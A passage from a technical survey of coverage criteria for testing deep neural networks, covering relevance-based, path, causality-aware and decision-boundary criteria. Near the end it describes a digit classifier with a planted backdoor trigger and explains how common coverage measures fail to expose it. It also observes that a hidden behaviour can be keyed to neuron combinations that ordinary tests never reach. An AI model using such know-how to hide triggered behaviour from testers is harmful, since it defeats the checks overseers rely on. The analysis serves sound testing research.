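where a is a neuron's activation, wⱼₖ is the weight from neuron j to neuron k in the next layer, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose three neurons feed the winning class, with activations of 2, 4 and 10 and weights of 3, 0.5 and 0. They contribute 6, 2 and 0 to a score of 8. These contributions are also their relevances, so the most active neuron has no relevance. If two earlier neurons contributed equally to the first neuron's sum, each receives half of its relevance, which is 3. The total relevance stays at 8 in every layer, apart from small losses due to ε.

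### Importance-driven coverage

Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, use relevance to pick out a few neurons and then look at their activations in combination. The tester supplies a trained network and its training data, and chooses a layer and the number of neurons to keep, m. Their tool, DeepImportance, then works as follows:

1. It calculates relevance for every training input, adds up each neuron's total, and keeps the m neurons in the layer with the highest totals.
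2. It groups each of these neurons' training activations into clusters of similar values. The number of clusters can differ between neurons. For each one, the tool picks the number that best keeps values close to their own cluster and far from the nearest other cluster.
3. It lists every combination of one cluster per neuron.
4. It assigns each test to the combination whose cluster centres are nearest to the test's activations.

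The score is the share of combinations covered by at least one test. For example, if one neuron has clusters centred on 0 and 6 and another has clusters centred on 1, 5 and 9, there are six combinations. A single test with activations of 5 and 2 covers the combination (6, 1), so the score is 1/6.

Like two-way combinatorial coverage, this criterion records which activations occur together. The number of combinations stays manageable only if m, the number of neurons kept, is small. Keeping all 84 neurons in LeNet-5's penultimate layer, with two clusters each, would give about 2 × 10²⁵ combinations. In the experiments, six neurons gave between 64 and 486 combinations, and twelve gave between 4,096 and 69,984. Since each test covers exactly one combination, 10,000 tests can cover at most about 14% of the largest set. LeNet-4's coverage score on the standard test images fell from 58.8% with six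 neurons to 4.5% with twelve.

Gerasimou and colleagues wanted the score to rise when test inputs varied in meaningful ways. To check this, they made one set of images with noise in the 2% of pixels most relevant to each answer, and another with noise in the same number of random pixels. They then added each set to the original test set. They used three LeNet digit classifiers, a 20-layer network for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and the steering network Dave-2. The table gives average scores over five runs with six neurons from the penultimate layer.

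| Network | Original tests | Random pixels changed | Relevant pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 34.6% | 38.0% | 38.8% |
| LeNet-4 | 58.8% | 64.2% | 65.8% |
| LeNet-5 | 47.0% | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10 network | 29.4% | 37.9% | 39.0% |
| Dave-2 | 19.1% | 26.0% | 28.5% |

Changing relevant pixels always gave a higher score on the newer criterion than changing random ones, whereas most of the older criteria gave higher scores for random pixels. On LeNet-4, for example, k-multisection coverage was 54.4% with random changes and 50.8% with relevant ones. But noise in random pixels alone accounts for roughly three quarters or more of each increase in the table. On the LeNet networks, the difference between relevant and random pixels is also smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Some difference is expected anyway, because the same method selected both the pixels and the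 neurons.

Gerasimou and colleagues tested images from four adversarial attacks and included a useful control that *DeepGauge* lacked, noisy images that the networks still classified with an average accuracy of 97.4%. On LeNet-5, the noisy images raised importance-driven coverage from 47.0% to 48.1%, and the attacks raised it to between 49.8% and 51.6%. Images from the CW attack raised it by 2.8 points but left boundary coverage unchanged. Importance-driven coverage therefore responds, though only slightly, to some errors that don't involve extreme activations.

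The choice of layer has a larger effect. In an experiment on LeNet-5's layers, the original test images scored 12.5% in the first layer and 35.8% in the penultimate one. (The paper elsewhere gives 47.0% for apparently the same layer, number of neurons and tests, and doesn't explain the difference.)

A more basic limitation is that adding up relevance over the training data favours neurons that are consistently relevant. A neuron with a relevance of 0.5 on each of 100 images has a total of 50. The tool would rank a neuron with a relevance of 5 on a single image lower, with a total of 5, even if that image were the only one showing a child in the road.

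### Neuron path coverage

*NPC* selects neurons separately for each input and covers all the hidden layers, so the tester doesn't have to choose a layer. It includes a neuron only if the neuron contributes to the answer, whereas DeepPath's k-step paths include neurons simply because they lie in successive layers.

For each training image, the tester ranks the neurons in each layer by relevance and keeps the highest until their combined relevance exceeds a fraction α of the class score. Only neurons with positive relevance qualify. The neurons kept across all layers form the image's critical decision path. If the class score is 8, α is 0.7 and a layer's relevances are 4, 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the threshold is 5.6 and the tester keeps the first two neurons.

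Storing and comparing a path for every training image would be slow, so the tester uses k-means clustering to sort the paths within each predicted class into k groups, according to which neurons they contain. Each group gets an abstract path, made up of the neurons that appear in more than a fraction β of the group's paths.

There are two ways to score a test suite. Structural path coverage compares the critical neurons of a test, S, with those of an abstract path, P, in each layer:

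similarity = |S ∩ P| / |S ∪ P|

If the abstract path contains neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the test's critical neurons are 1, 2 and 5, two of the five distinct neurons appear in both sets, so the similarity is 0.4. The tester compares each test in this way with all k abstract paths of its predicted class. The tester then divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal buckets and counts how many buckets the suite reaches, over every class, group and layer.

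Activation-based path coverage measures how strongly the neurons respond. For each group, it finds the training image whose path most resembles the test image's, then calculates the distance between the two images' activations along the abstract path. It sorts these distances into buckets between 0 and a chosen upper limit, which was 2 in the experiments. Both versions used 200 buckets.

Despite its name, this measure counts the similarity buckets that tests reach, not the paths they take. Another test with critical neurons 3, 4 and 6 shares none with the first test, but it also has a similarity of 0.4 to the abstract path above, so both fall in the same bucket. Comparing them with other groups may tell them apart, but isn't guaranteed to. Narrow layers also leave many buckets unreachable. In a layer of ten neurons, the similarity can take only 32 different values above zero, so a suite can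 reach at most 32 of the 200 buckets.

The researchers compared their two path criteria with neuron, k-multisection, boundary, surprise and importance-driven coverage on five image classifiers. For each classifier, they took 1,000 correctly classified images and replaced between 1% and 10% of them with misclassified ones. The number of images stayed the same, so any change in coverage had to come from the replacements. The path criteria generally rose as the number of misclassified images grew, and did so more steadily than the others. However, the researchers rescaled each criterion by its own range of change, so the comparison shows the direction of the change but not whether it was large enough to be useful.

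They also examined whether coverage was higher when a suite's answers were spread more evenly over the classes. With suites of 500 altered images, structural path coverage had correlations of 0.82 to 0.97 with this evenness on four networks. Much of this is built into the definition. A test can only reach buckets belonging to its predicted class, so in a ten-class network, a suite that always produces the same answer can't score above 10%. (The link can still fail in small suites, and with 100 images it was −0.06 on one network.)

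The activation-based version did less well than the paper's printed averages indicate. Those averages are correlations of 0.601 for suites of 100 images and 0.893 for suites of 500, but the figures for the four networks average only 0.303 and 0.493. For suites of 100, 0.303 is almost the same as the 0.298 average for importance-driven coverage.

### Does relevance identify causes?

Both criteria assume that the neurons with high relevance caused the answer. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) distinguishes features that causally affect a prediction from features that are only associated with it. The two can be hard to separate when a hidden factor influences both the feature and the prediction. Inside a network, though, a tester can test for a causal effect directly by changing a neuron's output and rerunning the rest of the network.

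Gerasimou and colleagues instead changed the most relevant pixels and measured how far the selected neurons' activations moved. On LeNet-5, the average distance was 4.18 for the selected neurons and 0.93 for randomly chosen ones. But relevance propagation had chosen both the pixels and the neurons, so this mainly shows that the method is internally consistent. Relevance also grows with activation, so the selected neurons may have had larger values to begin with. The measurement doesn't show whether these neurons changed the network's answer.

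*NPC* provides better evidence. The researchers set each image's critical neurons to zero and counted how often the network's answer changed, then did the same with all the other neurons. They also divided each path into fifths by relevance and set one fifth to zero at a time.

| Network and data | Neurons on path | Path off | All others off | Most relevant fifth off | Least relevant fifth off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
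| SADL-1, handwritten digits | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% | 99.1% | 49.0% |
| SADL-2, CIFAR-10 | 20.9% | 100% | 0% | 9.1% | 0.6% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% | 97.9% | 22.6% |
| AlexNet, house numbers | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% | 100% | 16.0% |
| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 6.2% |

The last four columns give the share of answers that changed.

As a set, the critical neurons matter much more than the rest. This partly follows from how the researchers selected them, since removing the neurons that support a class should lower that class's score, and removing the others also removes support for rival classes. The researchers also used similar results to choose α. Still, the method worked in networks with many nonlinear layers, where it could have failed.

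The evidence about individual neurons is weaker. Switching off the most relevant fifth of the path changed 97.9% of VGG16's answers on CIFAR-10 but only 9.1% of SADL-2's. SADL-2's answers may have changed less because several of its neurons have similar functions, so the rest can make up for those switched off. Switching off even the least relevant fifth changed almost half of SADL-1's answers. A criterion that keeps only six or eight neurons from a layer may therefore leave out others that are just as important.

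Relevance can also miss when a neuron's inactivity causes a decision. On the input (1, −1), the alarm stays silent because h2 is off, and turning h2 on would trigger the alarm. But the formula multiplies relevance by activation, so h2's relevance is 0. Some versions also distribute the bias's share among the neurons, which would give h2 a nonzero value, but that value wouldn't measure the effect of turning h2 on.

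These are weaknesses of one attribution method, and another might rank the neurons differently. Gerasimou and colleagues name DeepLIFT as a possible replacement but leave testing it to future work. Until someone compares coverage scores from different methods, a tester can't tell how much of a score reflects the tests and how much the choice of method.

### Causality-aware coverage

In *CC*, Ji, Ma, Yuan and Wang (2023) take a different approach that doesn't require attribution. They object that existing criteria don't adequately represent how one neuron influences the next. Sun and colleagues had already described sign-sign coverage as covering causal changes, but that criterion needs two tests that isolate one neuron. Their own criterion, causality-aware coverage, instead uses the statistics of the whole test suite.

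Ren and colleagues describe the calculation. The network becomes a graph with a node for each neuron and an arrow, or link, for each connection between adjacent layers. For every link, the tester asks whether the activations produced by the tests are enough to detect that the first neuron influences the second. The score is

CC = number of links recovered from the tests / number of links in the network

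The difficulty is that a neuron y usually receives inputs from many neurons at once. If x and another neuron v tend to rise together, y may appear to depend on x when it really depends on v. To reduce this effect, the tester shrinks each other neuron vᵢ according to its covariance with x:

αᵢ = |cov(vᵢ, x)| / Σⱼ |cov(vⱼ, x)|

vᵢ′ = (1 − αᵢ) vᵢ

For example, if two other neurons have covariances of 3 and 1 with x, the first keeps 25% of its activation and the second keeps 75%. The tester recalculates y with these smaller values and tests statistically whether the result is independent of x. If it isn't, the link counts as recovered.

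The adjustment is weak in wide layers. The αᵢ add up to 1, so if 500 neurons are equally correlated with x, each keeps 99.8% of its activation, and the statistical test could detect a dependence that comes from them. Recovering a link in such a layer therefore does not prove that the tests isolated it.

With the adjustment, the two silent inputs are enough for 100% causality-aware coverage of the alarm network's two output links, although neither sounds the alarm. The tester must repeat them often enough to give the statistical test sufficient data. When the tester checks the link from h1, h2 is the only other neuron, so h2's α is 1 and its adjusted activation is 0. The recalculated output is −0.5 when h1 is on and −1.5 when h1 is off, which shows that the output depends on h1. The link from h2 is covered in the same way.

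The calculation measures whether the tests vary the activations enough for someone to detect the links between neurons without consulting the network's weights, which already specify those links exactly. This is a reasonable measure of how informative a suite is, but it counts a link that barely affects the final answer as much as one that decides it. The definition also allows coverage to fall when a test is added, because the new test changes the covariances and could make a previously recovered link undetectable.

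Ji and colleagues evaluated the criterion on ordinary images, adversarial examples and backdoor inputs, which contain a trigger that an attacker has trained the network to respond to. They report that it outperformed earlier criteria with moderate overhead. According to Ren and colleagues, the networks tested were ResNet, VGG and LeNet. Zhenlan Ji's accompanying code, *DL_CC*, runs on CIFAR-10 by default and includes code from *DeepGauge* and surprise adequacy.

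### Access and cost

Measuring these criteria requires more than recorded activations. Relevance propagation needs the weights and a suitable rule for each type of layer. Causality-aware coverage needs the weights too, because the tester has to recalculate neurons with adjusted inputs. A team that can only send inputs to a model and read its answers can't use any of the three.

*NPC* gives calculation times for 1,000 images on VGG16 with CIFAR-10:

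| Criterion | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0 | 2.2 |
| Importance-driven coverage | 2.8 |
| K-multisection coverage | 54.7 |
| Surprise coverage, distance ratio | 73.0 |
| Structural path coverage | 91.2 |
| Activation-based path coverage | 135.5 |

These times exclude preparation, which for the importance and path criteria includes calculating relevance for the entire training set. The tester does this once per network, but developers would have to repeat it each time they retrain. Causality-aware coverage, like NLC, stores a covariance matrix for each layer it uses. Ren and colleagues limit it to three layers, citing Ji and colleagues' finding that three are enough.

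The tools can also be hard to get working. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) shortlisted importance-driven coverage for its experiments but left it out of the final selection, which was limited to criteria that the researchers could apply to their own models and data.

Neuron path coverage has so far been limited to feed-forward classifiers. The researchers say that relevance propagation doesn't support networks that output a number, although Gerasimou and colleagues had used it on Dave-2, which outputs a steering angle. In their 2026 study of language models, Ren and colleagues kept causality-aware coverage but excluded both relevance-based criteria because they considered the access requirements often impractical and the method unsuitable for models that generate text.

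In the 2025 doctoral thesis *Causality-Driven Interpretation and Inspection of Deep Learning Systems*, Ji argues that conventional testing and interpretation methods often rely on correlations that can be misleading, and includes causality-aware coverage among the alternatives. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole driving systems. Its tool, Causal-Fuzzer, builds a graph of how differences in the traffic scenario, the car's commands and safety violations affect one another, then favours tests that activate new links. The links concern events a safety engineer can recognise, so the tester doesn't have to work out what an individual neuron contributes.

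## Can tests cover a network's decision boundaries?

The criteria described so far count neurons, or combinations of neurons and the links between them. Testers can instead look for a classifier's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which its answer changes. In a ReLU network the two approaches are related, because the on-off states of the neurons determine the shape of the boundary.

### How neurons divide the input space

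If the alarm network's two inputs can take any real value, the possible inputs form a plane. The neuron h1 is on when x1 is above zero, and h2 is on when x2 is above zero, so the lines x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 divide the plane into four regions, one for each on-off pattern.

| h1 | h2 | Output | The alarm sounds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 + x2 − 1.5 | x1 + x2 > 1.5 |
| on | off | x1 − 1.5 | x1 > 1.5 |
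| off | on | x2 − 1.5 | x2 > 1.5 |
| off | off | −1.5 | never |

Within each region the on-off pattern is fixed, so the network computes a linear function. The alarm's boundary crosses three of the four regions. It follows the line x1 = 1.5 where h2 is off, runs from (1.5, 0) to (0, 1.5) where both neurons are on, and follows the line x2 = 1.5 where h1 is off.

Larger ReLU networks have the same structure. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that each region is convex, so a straight line between two inputs in a region stays inside it. Neurons in the first layer cut the input space along flat surfaces. Cuts made by later neurons are flat within a region but can bend where they meet a cut from an earlier layer. The decision boundary is also made of flat pieces, because every class score is linear within a region.

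### Covering activation patterns

Activation-pattern coverage is the share of the possible on-off patterns that a test suite produces. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* compares these patterns to the execution paths of a program. But a suite can test every region without producing every answer available in each. The tests (−1, −1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) produce all four patterns, but none of them sets off the alarm. Producing every available answer in every region takes seven tests, two in each of the three regions that the boundary crosses and one in the fourth.

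N neurons have 2ᴺ conceivable patterns, although some of these may be impossible. Suppose the alarm network had a third hidden neuron, relu(x1 + x2 − 1). It could never be on while the other two were off, since two negative numbers can't add up to more than 1. Seven of the eight patterns remain. For one layer of N neurons and n inputs, with the cuts in general position, the number of regions is

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

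where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of N. With three neurons and two inputs this gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. If there are many more neurons than inputs, the sum is roughly Nⁿ/n!. If there are no more neurons than inputs, it is the full 2ᴺ.

Researchers can construct deep networks whose number of regions grows exponentially with depth, but Hanin and Rolnick found that ordinary networks have far fewer. They proved that, under certain assumptions about a network's random weights and biases, the average number of regions in a given volume has an upper limit that resembles the one-layer formula and doesn't depend on depth. They also trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for points on a plane. The 96 neurons have about 8 × 10²⁸ conceivable patterns, while the formula predicts 96²/2, or 4,608, regions. The networks started with about that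 many, and training never increased the number by more than a small factor.

This doesn't make full pattern coverage feasible for image classifiers. The count was small because the inputs had only two dimensions. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixels, more than the network has neurons, so the formula allows all 2⁹⁶ patterns. Hanin and Rolnick found similarly small counts when they trained networks on MNIST, but they counted regions only within two-dimensional slices of the image space, and there are infinitely many such slices.

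Testers could still cover a chosen slice or line. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, concludes that the number of regions along a line or curve grows in proportion to the number of neurons. A score for the whole input space would need the total number of regions as its denominator, but Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, call enumerating the regions prohibitive and estimate their number by sampling activation patterns. A tester can therefore list the patterns a test suite has produced without knowing what percentage of the possible patterns they represent.

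### Neuron boundaries and decision boundaries

Neuron boundary coverage measures whether tests push neurons outside their training ranges, not whether the tests check both sides of the decision boundary. Suppose the alarm network's training inputs lay between −1 and 1, so that each hidden neuron ranged from 0 to 1. The test (1.2, −1) takes h1 outside its range but does not trigger the alarm. The tests (0.74, 0.74) and (0.76, 0.76) lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary but add nothing to neuron boundary coverage.

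Usman and colleagues measured neuron boundary coverage of 0.58% to 5.55% for the standard test sets of their five networks. These low scores don't show how close the test inputs were to a point where a network's answer changes.

### Safety coverage

One way to approach the decision boundary is to divide the whole input space into small boxes and run a test in each. Sun and colleagues call this safety coverage and attribute it to Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. (Their own version counts activation patterns instead of boxes. They call the resulting regions "hyper-rectangles", although these often have slanting sides.)

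A single test shows more about its box when the network's output can change only slowly. If each input to the alarm network changes by at most r, the output changes by at most 2r. At (0.5, 0.5) the output is −0.5, so one test there shows that the alarm stays silent as long as neither input moves by more than 0.25. Wicker and colleagues offer safety guarantees only for networks with a known limit of this kind, which are called Lipschitz networks.

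The boxes have to be smaller near the boundary. At (0.7, 0.7) the output is −0.1, and the same calculation guarantees an unchanged answer only for input changes of up to 0.05. A tester would therefore need the most boxes near the boundary.

The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If the alarm's two inputs each range from −2 to 2, boxes with sides of 0.5 require 64 tests. For a 784-pixel image, just dividing each pixel's range in half produces about 10²³⁶ boxes. Sun and colleagues describe full safety coverage as computationally intractable, so in practice testers can only examine the regions around particular inputs.

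### Distance to the nearest change of answer

A tester can ask how far a single input is from the nearest input to which the network gives a different answer. Wicker and colleagues call an adversarial example's distance from the original image its severity, and look for the example with the smallest distance. Their method needs no access to the network's weights. It uses a standard image-processing technique to find prominent features, such as unusually light or dark areas, then searches for a sequence of pixel changes within those features that changes the network's answer.

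Given a minute per image, the method was competitive with existing attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It found some adversarial examples for the object-recognition network YOLO in less than a second. But any adversarial example gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, because a closer one may exist. A guarantee like the one for the alarm network gives a lower limit. The gap between the two limits may be wide for large networks.

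The distance from an input to the decision boundary is easy to calculate if the nearest piece of the boundary lies in the input's own activation region. From (0.5, 0.5), the distance is the size of the output divided by the length of its gradient, 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. This calculation fails from (−1, −1) because the output is flat in that region and no boundary crosses it. The nearest point where the answer changes is about 2.47 away, in the region where both neurons are on.

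Even a correct distance to the nearest decision boundary doesn't identify which boundary it is. A digit that is almost a 1 and one that is almost a 9 may be the same distance from their nearest boundaries. An adequacy measure based on distance therefore also needs to distinguish between pairs of classes.

Kao and colleagues include such a measure, deep boundary coverage, in their 2026 toolkit ADEPT. The measure follows DeepBoundary, a 2022 method that judges a test set by how its inputs are distributed relative to the decision boundary. ADEPT first locates boundary points by bisection. In general, bisection starts with two inputs that get different answers, tests the point halfway between them, keeps the half whose ends still get different answers, then repeats. For the alarm network, starting with (0, 0) and (1, 1), ten steps narrow the gap in each coordinate to less than 0.001.

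The user sets how close the two ends must get and the maximum number of boundary points to search for per pair of classes. Ten classes make 45 pairs, while ImageNet's thousand classes make 499,500. A full score would therefore depend on which points the search found, and much of the boundary could remain unexplored. Kao and colleagues describe the tool's design but report no coverage scores.

### Pairs on either side of the boundary

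Testers of ordinary software have long looked for faults at the edges of a program's rules. If a child's fare applies below age 16, they try both 15 and 16. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) automates the search for such pairs. It ranks them by a "program derivative", which is high when two close inputs produce very different outputs. Dobslaw and Feldt extend the search to machine learning in *Automated Boundary Identification for Machine Learning Classifiers*. *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (2021) likewise represents the borders between classes as a set of data pairs.

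The best-known version for neural networks is DeepJanus, presented in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020). It is designed to map the "frontier of behaviours", a set of pairs of similar inputs where the system behaves correctly on one and incorrectly on the other.

DeepJanus starts from inputs that the system handles correctly. To keep its changes realistic, it doesn't alter pixels directly. It represents a digit as a series of smooth curves and a road as a line through control points, then moves the points. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly changes the pairs and selects the best according to two scores:

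f₁ = distance to the nearest saved pair − k × distance between the two members

f₂ = e(first member) × e(second member), or −1 if the product isn't positive

The algorithm maximises f₁, which favours pairs that differ from those already saved but whose two members are similar to each other. It minimises f₂, where e is positive when the network behaves correctly and negative when it makes a mistake. For a digit, e is the confidence in the right answer minus the highest confidence in any other. If one image of a 5 has confidences of 0.8 for 5 and 0.15 for 6, and its partner has 0.3 and 0.6, the values of e are 0.65 and −0.3. Their product is negative, so the two images lie on opposite sides of the frontier.

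A mistake matters only if the system should be able to handle the input. Riccio and Tonella asked people to identify the misclassified digits, and counted an image as valid if these people saw the same digit as in the original. For roads, they checked whether the sharpest bend met American design guidelines. They tested a good and a poor version of each system.

| System | Valid inputs on the failing side |
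|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 99.1% accuracy | 69 of 90 |
| Digit classifier, 84.3% accuracy | 82 of 90 |
| Steering network trained on varied roads | 1 of 142 |
| Steering network trained on one winding road | 56 of 229 |

In the steering task, the better network left the road almost only on bends sharper than the guidelines allow, whereas the other failed on many roads that an engineer could have built. The digit classifiers differed less, and even the one with 99.1% accuracy misclassified many recognisable images. People were less sure of those images, though, with an average confidence in the valid ones of 0.46 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.52 for the poorer classifier's.

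Riccio and Tonella also measure the frontier's radius, the average distance of its inputs from a simple reference such as a straight road or a digit in a computer font. For the failing digits, the radius was 10.60 for the better classifier and 10.33 for the worse one, a difference of under 3% between networks of very different accuracy. For the failing roads, it was 57.2 and 55.6. Riccio and Tonella call this difference significant too, but its p-value of 0.09 is above their threshold of 0.05.

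Neither the radius nor the number of pairs measures coverage. A hundred nearly identical pairs would have a large radius if they were all far from the reference. The number of pairs depends on how different the tester requires a new pair to be before the algorithm saves it. DeepJanus is designed to spread its pairs out, but it can't estimate how much of the frontier it has missed.

### Finding realistic boundary inputs

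DeepJanus needs a model that describes the input in terms of curves or roads, and nobody has such a model for everyday photographs. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative network instead. Its tool, Mimicry, generates an image and identifies the classifier's second most likely class. It then generates an image of that class and blends the generator's internal representations of the two images, layer by layer, until the classifier assigns both classes the same probability.

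An experiment compared Mimicry with DeepJanus and Sinvad, another tool that uses a generative network. Each tool could query the classifier up to 15,000 times per boundary input. One measure was the escape ratio, the share of results for which the original class was no longer among the classifier's top two. On CIFAR-10, this was 0% for Mimicry and 30% for Sinvad. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, it was 7% for Mimicry and 59% for Sinvad.

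People then looked at some of the images and selected every class they could recognise. The table shows how often they recognised any class in Mimicry's images, and how often they recognised one of the two classes the image was supposed to lie between.

| Dataset | Any class, Mimicry | One of the two, Mimicry | One of the two, Sinvad | One of the two, DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5% | 88.2% | 62.8% | 78.0% |
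| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 94.4% | 69.7% | 48.1% | 47.4% |
| House numbers | 86.5% | 56.5% | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 55.9% | 37.5% | not applicable |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 71.1% | 25.2% | 30.7% | not applicable |

Mimicry does better than the other tools on the first four datasets, but its results worsen steadily as the images become more complex. On ImageNet, people saw neither intended class three quarters of the time. Such an image lies on the classifier's boundary, but it is unclear what the correct label would be or whether the classifier would ever receive a similar image. The study used only ten images per tool for each dataset, so small differences may be due to chance.

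Label coverage, the closest thing to a coverage score in this work, measures how evenly the boundary inputs are spread over the possible rival classes. Weißl and colleagues report that Mimicry significantly outperforms the other tools on it, but their statistical tests support this in only three of eight comparisons. They also point out that an even spread may be the wrong goal, since a 7 can plausibly turn into a 1 but probably has no direct boundary with an 8.

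Another problem is that Weißl and colleagues measure closeness to the boundary in the classifier's output probabilities, which depend on the scale of the network's final scores. Suppose an image has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes. Multiplying the final scores by 10 changes these to about 0.98 and 0.02, but leaves every predicted class and every boundary the same. By this measure the image is now much further from the boundary, although its distance in the input space hasn't changed.

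More realistic test inputs can also be less varied. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) studies a setting that keeps a generator closer to typical images while it searches for boundary inputs. Tightening the setting makes the images more faithful but less diverse, so a tester who accepts only realistic images may explore less of the boundary.

Boundary inputs can be useful even without a coverage score. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* reports success rates up to three times as high on separate tracks after driving conditions from the edge of failure were added to the training data. *Boundary sampling to boost mutation testing for deep learning models* selects between 3% and 20% of a test set and finds that this subset can largely replace the whole set for calculating mutation scores. For most kinds of mutant,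 the subset also reveals the defect's effects better than the whole set does. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, however, images pushed towards the boundary killed only about as many mutants as ordinary images.

### When the boundary is in the wrong place

Sampling a boundary thoroughly doesn't show that it is in the right place. Suppose a training error made the alarm sound only when h1 + h2 exceeded 1.9, although the correct limit was 1.5. A tester could collect closely spaced pairs all along the learned boundary, such as (0.9, 0.9) and (1, 1), and get a perfect boundary score. The alarm should sound for both of these inputs, but it sounds only for the second. To detect the error, the tester needs to know the correct outputs.

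DeepJanus uses the correct answer for the original input as the correct answer for the changed input too. For the better digit classifier, people saw a different digit in 21 of the 90 images, so that answer was doubtful for those images.

A network may also have boundaries where nobody expects them. Downing and Bultan, who analyse several regions of the input space together, find inputs away from the expected decision boundaries that break a classifier's robustness. They also try to increase coverage of the confusion matrix, a table of true classes against predicted ones. With ten classes there are 90 possible kinds of mistake, few enough for a tester to cover them all. However, one example of a 7 misread as a 1 leaves other ways of making the same mistake untested.

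Missing boundaries are harder to find. If a driving network classifies an overturned lorry as open road from every angle, a boundary search won't find a pair of those views with different answers. The tester has to think of including an overturned lorry.

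## Does covering a network's internals cover its behaviour?

A tester who counts neurons doesn't have to think of the overturned lorry, because the list of items to cover comes from the network itself. This helps only if internal states track behaviour, so that an input that puts the network into a new state usually brings out a new behaviour, and a suite that has reached every listed state has few behaviours left to find. *DeepXplore* relied on this assumption. It cited research suggesting that each neuron tends to extract one feature independently of the others, and concluded that neuron coverage gives a good estimate of how many of a network's "rules" an input exercises. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* went further and said that an ideal criterion should guarantee that each part of the network's internal decision logic has been tested by at least one input.

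Software testers make a similar assumption about code. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* explains that they treat inputs that cover the same code as homogeneous, meaning that either all of them trigger a failure or none does.

### Different states, same answer

If no connections skip a layer of a feed-forward network, the activations in that layer determine everything after it, so two inputs with identical activations there must produce the same output. Inputs with different activations can also produce the same output. The alarm network adds h1 and h2, so the hidden activations (0.9, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8) both give an output of −0.3.

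In larger networks, activations can change in many more ways without affecting the output. The 84 neurons in LeNet-5's penultimate layer feed only ten class scores. Ten linear equations in 84 unknowns leave at least 74 independent directions in which the activations could change without altering any score. Some of these changes are impossible in practice, because ReLU activations can't be negative and an image has to produce the new values. But a tester usually cares about the network's answer rather than its exact scores, and many more changes leave the answer the same. A test suite can therefore keep reaching new sections or combinations while the network gives the same answers.

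### Same coverage, different answers

Identical activations guarantee identical answers, but coverage criteria record only a summary of the activations, such as whether a neuron was on. Inputs with the same summary can get different answers. For example, the faulty alarm sounds only above 1.9 instead of 1.5. The inputs (0.5, 0.5), (0.9, 0.9) and (1, 1) all turn on both hidden neurons, but the network gets only (0.9, 0.9) wrong, so the three inputs are not homogeneous even though they share an on-off pattern.

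Adding up the covered items over a whole suite loses more information, which is how two tests could activate both hidden neurons without sounding the alarm. The gap widens quickly as a behaviour depends on more neurons. Suppose a network has 20 neurons, each active on a random half of all inputs, independently of the others, and does something unusual only when all 20 are active at once. Ten random tests have a 98% chance of activating every neuron, but only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering the unusual behaviour. Two-way combinatorial coverage doesn't help much. Forty random tests would almost certainly produce all 760 on-off states of the neuron pairs, but would still have only about a 1 in 26,000 chance of triggering the behaviour.

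Real neurons aren't independent, so these odds are only illustrative. But someone who wants to hide a behaviour can choose a combination that ordinary inputs never produce.

### A network with a hidden trigger

Usman and colleagues tested coverage criteria on a digit classifier with a planted trigger. They put a small white square in the bottom right corner of 600 of the 60,000 training images, and the network learned to classify images with the square as 7s. It classified 98.63% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 10.38% of test images with the square, about the same as the share of test images that really are 7s.

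They then took 1,000 ordinary test images and replaced between 1% and 10% of them with triggered ones. Neuron coverage at threshold 0 and value-value coverage were already at 100% before any triggered images were added, so a tester using either as a stopping rule would have finished without seeing the network's most dangerous behaviour. Sign-sign coverage stayed at 0% throughout, and four other measures, including neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5, fell as triggered images replaced ordinary ones.

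The criteria based on training ranges did better, with k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage all rising with the number of triggered images. Usman and colleagues also counted how many inputs covered each item. In the suites without triggered images, no neuron left its training range on more than one input. With 100 triggered images, one neuron left its range on about 65 inputs, so it evidently responded far more strongly to the square than to ordinary digits.

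However, this result probably depends on which images set the ranges, and those seem to have been clean. If the 600 triggered training images had been included, they should have raised that neuron's recorded maximum, and 65 of the 100 test images would have been unlikely to exceed it. A tester who didn't know about the trigger would set the ranges using all the training data, including the triggered images, and the same neuron might then never leave its range.

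### Rescaling a neuron

Changing two weights in the alarm network has already lowered its neuron coverage without altering any answer. The same change works on every ReLU neuron, because for any positive number c

relu(c × z) = max(0, c × z) = c × relu(z)

Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c therefore multiplies its activation by c. If we also divide its outgoing weights by c, the next layer receives what it received before, so the network's outputs stay the same for every input.

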